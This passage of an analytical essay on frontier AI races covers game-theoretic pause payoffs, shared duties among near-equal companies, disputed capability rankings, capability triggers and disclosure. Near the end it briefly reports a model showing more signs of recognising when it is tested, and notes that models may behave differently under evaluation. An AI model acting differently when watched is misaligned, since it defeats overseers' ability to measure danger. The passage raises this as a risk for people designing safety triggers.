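| 0.2 | Leader pauses, follower races | 88% | 62% | 6% |

When both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If they are equally advanced and only one pauses, that chance barely falls, and the state that pauses will probably lose. A state far ahead can cut the chance by more than half by pausing alone, and it will probably still win.

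For equals, then, the useful act is a proposal. These are the payoffs for two level states, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **A races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

By the earlier confidence formula, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 79% likely to do so. That is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor, though a public offer with outside checks might provide some of it. If both came to think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought before, so that *C* was 4, the required confidence would fall to 31%. Alarming evidence that both sides accept can therefore greatly reduce the trust A needs in order to pause.

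But at this level of *C*, the assurance game lasts only while the lead is below about 0.03, which gives the leader at most a 58% chance of winning when both act alike. At leads between about 0.03 and 0.17, both states race. At a lead of 0.1, the follower gets 0.34 by racing while the leader pauses, 0.27 if both pause and −0.07 if both race. The follower then has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone isn't enough and the leader needs a conditional commitment with inspections.

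Whether to propose, promise or stop therefore depends on the size of the lead. A proposal may be enough between equals, a small lead calls for an enforceable bargain, and a unilateral pause makes most sense for a side that is well ahead. A narrow lead generally makes talking more useful and stopping alone less useful.

We can't tell from the model which of these applies to a lead of seven weeks, because Δ isn't measured in units of time. Seven weeks could be decisive if the finish were three months away, but hardly matter if it were ten years away.

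The numbers are also assumptions. Roussel and colleagues, whose preprint has not been peer reviewed, chose 15% after looking at surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. In their model, the two states choose only once, so neither can start with a small concession and see what happens. Both know how far apart they are and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The race ends when one of them succeeds, whereas a real loser might go on to build its own dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

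The model's assumptions also favor pausing, because a state that pauses can still win. A pause in the model is closer to careful development than to a complete stop. A company that stopped completely while an equal rival carried on would not reduce the 15% unless it started again in time to win.

The thresholds are based on self-interest, and a moral duty may require more. A state level with its rival pauses alone only when *C* is at least 8.9. Someone who counts everyone a catastrophe would kill, not just one state's losses, could easily put *C* higher. Even a three-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe would then be worth a likely defeat. A narrow lead justifies refusing to pause alone only if the pause would achieve almost nothing or the rival would use its victory very badly.

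### A duty shared by near-equals

A company seven weeks ahead can delay the frontier by at most about seven weeks if its rivals don't slow down too. Its extra share of causal responsibility is also smaller when its lead is narrow. In the earlier example of two developers whose dangerous systems arrive three months apart, the leader accounts for 62.5% of a year's exposure. If they arrive seven weeks apart, its share is about 57%.

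The leader also loses some of its leverage. When two companies are nearly level, either can make an agreement worthless by refusing to join, so they have about equal power over the result.

Someone may still have a duty. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a group of strangers can be to blame for failing to organise itself. In one of her cases, a collapsed building traps a man, and three passers-by could free him together, but they can't agree how to do it and he dies. Stephanie Collins defined the individual's duty more exactly in "Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties" (2013). She argued that when only a group could prevent some harm and no organised group exists yet, each person who could belong to it has a duty to take steps towards forming one.

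On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have a duty to offer terms, respond to the other's and help set up the checks. Neither could excuse itself by pointing out that the other was a few weeks ahead. Sharing the duty wouldn't halve it. If two people must work together to lift a beam off a trapped man, each has to lift properly, and whoever walks off has let him down completely. The duty is still special, because companies far behind the frontier don't have it in the same form, but it belongs to a leading group rather than a single leader.

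Which companies the group must include depends on how long the agreement is meant to last. A company four months behind can't pass the members during a three-month halt, so they can manage without it, but it can during a six-month halt. On the July figures, OpenAI and Anthropic could have agreed to a short halt by themselves, but they would have needed Moonshot for a long one. As Google, Meta or xAI catch up, the group must include them too.

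A shared duty also makes sense because the lead changes hands quickly. On Epoch's scores, Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI in June 2026, and OpenAI had regained it by September. The Washington Naval Conference took almost three months to produce a treaty, even though its three main governments all wanted one. If the duty to start talks fell only on the leading company, it would often pass to another company before the talks were over. A company could also escape the duty by holding back a finished model until a rival had released one.

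Some company still has to propose restraint first, and companies that are nearly equal can each wait for the other to do it. The leader may be the obvious one to begin, but only by convention, and two proposals on the same day would do no harm. A company in second place with workable terms should publish them.

### When the follower should give way

OpenAI's charter puts the duty on a follower, since it promises that OpenAI will stand aside for a project close to building AGI and help it. This makes sense because a leader that pauses uses up the lead that gives it time for safety work, while a follower that stands down extends that lead. If one of the top two companies had left the race in July, the other's lead would have grown from a few weeks to about four months, because Moonshot, the next company, was that far behind.

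Assistance could also help because a follower that can expect a share of the benefits has less reason to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering the winner's advantage *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the value of *C* at which evenly matched states will pause together from 1.6 to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues likewise thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number. But a merger concentrates power, and the company left in front might use its longer lead to make money instead of to be careful.

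A narrow lead also makes the promise hard to apply. Two companies seven weeks apart could both meet the charter's typical trigger, and if both had made the promise, each would have to stand aside for the other. They would need another rule to decide which one stops, such as one based on the result of an agreed test on an agreed date.

It isn't clear that OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, as a company might if it meant to keep competing. Artificial Analysis still ranked the new model behind Anthropic's best. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic isn't close enough to AGI or doesn't share its values. It could also say that a company seven weeks behind could well reach AGI first, in which case the promise would not yet apply.

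## When the lead is disputed or hidden

In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each came first in at least one ranking of AI models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on the 9th, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the 17th, first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields where AI could be most valuable. ITHome reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers.

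Humanity's Last Exam is a test made up of very hard questions written by experts, and HLE-Diamond is a refined version with 1,000 questions. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

| Measure | First | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 11 November |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 18 November |
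| HLE-Diamond | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 17 November |
| ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | 3 September |
| GDPx | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 26 November |
| Arena, overall | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 9–15 November |
| Company revenue | Google | 2026 |
| Computing power | Google, probably | 2026 |

Some of these rankings could easily change. Fable 5.2 was missing from Arena's top ten, perhaps because Arena ranks a new model only once it has enough votes. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, described those two models as the top two on the index.

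Google ranks first in revenue mostly because of advertising. If only sales of AI products count, the leader is either OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's own researchers can also use only part of its computing power, because it rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic.

### Why the rankings disagree

A company can be ahead in one skill and behind in another. In September GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall in one edition of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.1 won by 167 to 164 on software engineering, as Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each skill gets. Since October Artificial Analysis (2026) has weighted office work, coding, science and general ability at a quarter each. That is reasonable, but someone worried about AI systems that build their successors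 would give much more weight to coding and research.

Changing the tests can change which model leads, even if the models stay the same. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the new model five points behind Fable 5.1. By 7 September, after Artificial Analysis had revised its index twice, the two models were level. It had dropped a science test that had become too easy and added two tests of office work.

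The lead can also depend on how much computation a model spends on a problem, which developers let customers choose. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting, but one setting lower, the lead becomes a tie at 62, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The most striking difference comes from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two scores from the same month, 62.7% and 99.9%. The software around the model made the difference:

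| | Standard set-up | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between steps | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's own reasoning, with long conversations compressed |
| Score at medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run with the best score | $26,098 | $18,817 |

The model has to rebuild its understanding of a game from its notes in the standard set-up, but can pick up where it left off in OpenAI's. ARC Prize reports the scores separately because they have different uses. The standard score is better for comparing companies because every model uses the same set-up. OpenAI's higher score is a better guide to what someone with its tools can do with the model, and so to how dangerous the model could be.

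A high score from a special set-up can also be misleading. The Decoder described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with handmade software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The software presumably contained its makers' knowledge of the game. This objection applies less to OpenAI's set-up, which manages the model's memory and isn't built around particular puzzles. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use it, so the 99.9% score doesn't show how far ahead of them OpenAI was.

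### Systems that outsiders can't rank

Public rankings cover only systems that outsiders can test. Live Science reported that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI knew how capable that model was, but readers of the rankings could compare only GPT-6 Astra with its rivals. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one of its frontier models in the autumn.

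When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it described the model as "our first externally released model" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model at that level helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher would. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

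Some systems are also released only to selected users. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with weaker safeguards, and that only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

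The delay before release can easily be longer than the lead. GPT-4 finished training about seven months before OpenAI released it, while the lead estimated from public scores in September 2026 was about seven weeks. Suppose company A's released model is seven weeks ahead of company B's, but B keeps its models in-house 13 weeks longer than A does. B is actually six weeks ahead, but every public ranking puts A first.

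Each company sees all of its own systems but only the ones its rivals have released. It will overestimate its own position if it forgets that they have unreleased systems too, but if it overcorrects for what they might be hiding, it will think it is behind when it is actually ahead.

The second mistake, wrongly believing that a rival is ahead, helped lead to the atomic bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and many scientists joined the Allied bomb project because they feared that Germany was ahead. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only to deter a German bomb, left the following month, but almost nobody else did. An AI company that learns it is ahead may find it just as hard to stop.

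### The incentive to be first and second

If being first brings a burden, a company has reason to claim the lead when it talks to investors and deny it when governments discuss restraint. It may be able to do both without lying. Anthropic could truthfully tell investors that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, and tell a regulator that the model is tied with others at a more normal setting.

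Claims to first place are easy to document. Live Science reported that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman suggested people might one day look back on it as the first AGI. Hindustan Times presented Fable 5.2's results as the momentum Anthropic wanted before going public. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

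These are boasts, and to show evasion we would need an example of the same company playing down the same lead when someone asked it to slow down. Some of OpenAI's behaviour points the other way, since it volunteered that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High level, and Mowshowitz credited it for "admitting this rather than dodging".

Governments have behaved much as the theory predicts. The World Trade Organization lets members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, a status that brings lighter obligations. South Korea was rich enough to join the OECD in 1996, but it kept claiming developing status for its farm trade and agreed only in 2019 not to do so in future negotiations. If a duty to propose restraint first depended on each AI company's own account of its rank, companies would have a similar reason to understate their position.

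Securities law could help keep companies' claims about who leads consistent, because it punishes false statements to investors about important facts. But courts usually excuse vague praise of a product, so a company commits itself to very little by calling its model "state of the art", and to much more by saying that its best internal model is three months ahead.

### Different duties for different companies

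The three grounds for a special duty can apply without a single leader, because each is measured differently. Leverage depends on market and political weight, including control over chips and customers. The safety buffer depends on how many months a follower would need to catch up, counting unreleased systems. Causal responsibility for danger depends on who built the most dangerous existing system, whether or not it tops a ranking. At the end of November, three or more companies could have led on at least one of these measures.

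Google arguably has the most leverage, because it probably has the most computing power and one of its competitors depends on its chips.

Anthropic seemed to have the longest lead, but it shrank quickly. Fable 5.2 led Epoch's index by five points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the gap between the two companies' best models on the Artificial Analysis index fell from eight points to three.

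The most dangerous system may have been OpenAI's. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. Without the safeguards for public use, the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best model for such work.

But a much weaker model could be more dangerous if anyone can download it. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked backwards from such fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Unlike OpenAI, which can withdraw access to its model, Z.ai can't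 recall the copies of GLM 5.3 that people have downloaded.

Google might have the strongest duty to bring the other companies into talks, Anthropic to spend time on caution, and OpenAI or Z.ai to reduce the danger from a system it has already built. None of them could escape its duty by showing that another company leads on a different measure.

### Acting without knowing who leads

For the safety buffer at least, the months of lead still matter, and nobody may know them. Suppose one of three companies is three months ahead of the other two, which are level, but each is equally likely to be the one in front. Suppose also that a company that knew it was leading would owe a three-month stop. There are several ways to share out that duty:

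| Rule | Time each company stops | Delay to the frontier | Total time given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known leader stops (for comparison) | Leader 3 months, others 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Weight the duty by the chance of leading | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
| Everyone who might lead stops | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Whoever reaches the leader's present capability stops | 3 months, on reaching it | 3 months | 9 months |
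| A joint promise takes effect once all three sign | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |

If the leader has a duty to pause for three months and three companies are equally likely to be in the lead, weighting the duty by probability means each pauses for one month. This delays the frontier by only one month, even though the split looks fair. The pauses by the two companies that aren't in front don't delay it at all. The rule works much better for money. If the leader owed $300 million for safety research, three payments of $100 million would fund as much research as one of $300 million.

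Such a rule could use the probabilities from Epoch AI's new method, which Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The method gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. If those had been the only two contenders, dividing a three-month stop in proportion to their chances would have required OpenAI to stop for about nine weeks and Anthropic for about three and a half. But the probabilities cover only public models and the skills that Epoch measures, and one release can reverse them.

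Giving the full duty to every company that might be first restores the delay and keeps the companies in the same order, but it also makes two companies stop for a danger that only the third is creating. If one of the three ignores the rule, there is a one-in-three chance that it is the leader. In that case the frontier doesn't slow down, and the two companies that follow the rule fall from three months behind to six. Averaged over the three companies that might ignore the rule, the delay is two months instead of three.

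A *capability trigger* avoids the need to know who is ahead. It is a level of capability at which any developer must take a stated step, such as stopping for three months. The leader reaches it first and stops. The followers reach it three months later and stop in turn, by which time the leader has started again. Each company gives up as much as under the previous rule, but only if and when its own system reaches the dangerous level.

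A trigger avoids disputes about who leads, but people can still dispute how to measure a system. If the level had been 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been below it in the standard set-up and far above it in OpenAI's. The rule would have to count the highest score the developer can get by any means, including its private tools. It would also have to apply from a system's first internal use, or a company could avoid the trigger by not releasing the system.

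A model may distort the measurement by behaving differently in tests, so it could pass the dangerous level without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was in a test. Setting the trigger somewhat below the dangerous level would allow for such errors but cause some unnecessary stops.

*Simultaneous conditional commitments* are promises that all take effect once enough companies have signed, so no company has to stop alone or admit to being the leader. If any of three companies might be in the lead, all three should ideally sign, but requiring this lets any one of them block the agreement by staying out. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and still hasn't taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first.

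A lower threshold reduces that risk but may let the leader stay outside. If two signatures are enough and the third company refuses, the average delay is two months, as before, but the two signatories know who is missing before they stop. A threshold can also make one hesitant party very powerful. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if it was ratified by countries that together produced 55% of the developed world's 1990 emissions. Once the United States had refused, the protocol needed Russia. Russia obtained European support for joining the World Trade Organization at about the time it agreed to ratify.

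The best rule therefore depends on what the duty requires. For a stop, a trigger seems better than the other rules if outsiders can check it, and a joint promise is a good way to get companies to accept one. But a company with a one-in-three chance of leading can't usefully make a third of a proposal, and making a whole one requires little sacrifice. If a leader's proposal would do good worth ten times the proposer's sacrifice, such a company can expect its proposal to do good worth more than three times its sacrifice. Each of the three should therefore propose restraint without waiting to find out which is ahead.

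### Whether to reveal one's position

All these rules work better if companies disclose how advanced their models are. OpenAI partly did this in November, when it published its perplexity figures and asked other developers to publish theirs, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Those figures could reveal progress that released products don't show.

But openness can do harm. A follower that learns it is only a few weeks behind may hurry, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing everyone's position can make a disaster more likely. A company that announces a large lead also gives thieves a better reason to steal its AI model. These dangers are a stronger reason not to publish exact scores than not to share them with anyone. An outside body could collect the figures in confidence and announce only that some company had reached a trigger, or tell the signatories of an agreement whether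 a non-signatory was close enough to overtake them.

The case for disclosure is strongest when a company knows that a rival is making a sacrifice because of a mistaken belief. Suppose A pauses development for three months because it believes it is in front, while B has an unreleased system two months ahead of A's. A's pause doesn't slow the frontier, and only B knows that. B gains from its silence, and A can't discover its error from public rankings. Even if B has no general duty to publish its results, it ought to tell A, or an evaluator both trust, that A isn't the leader.
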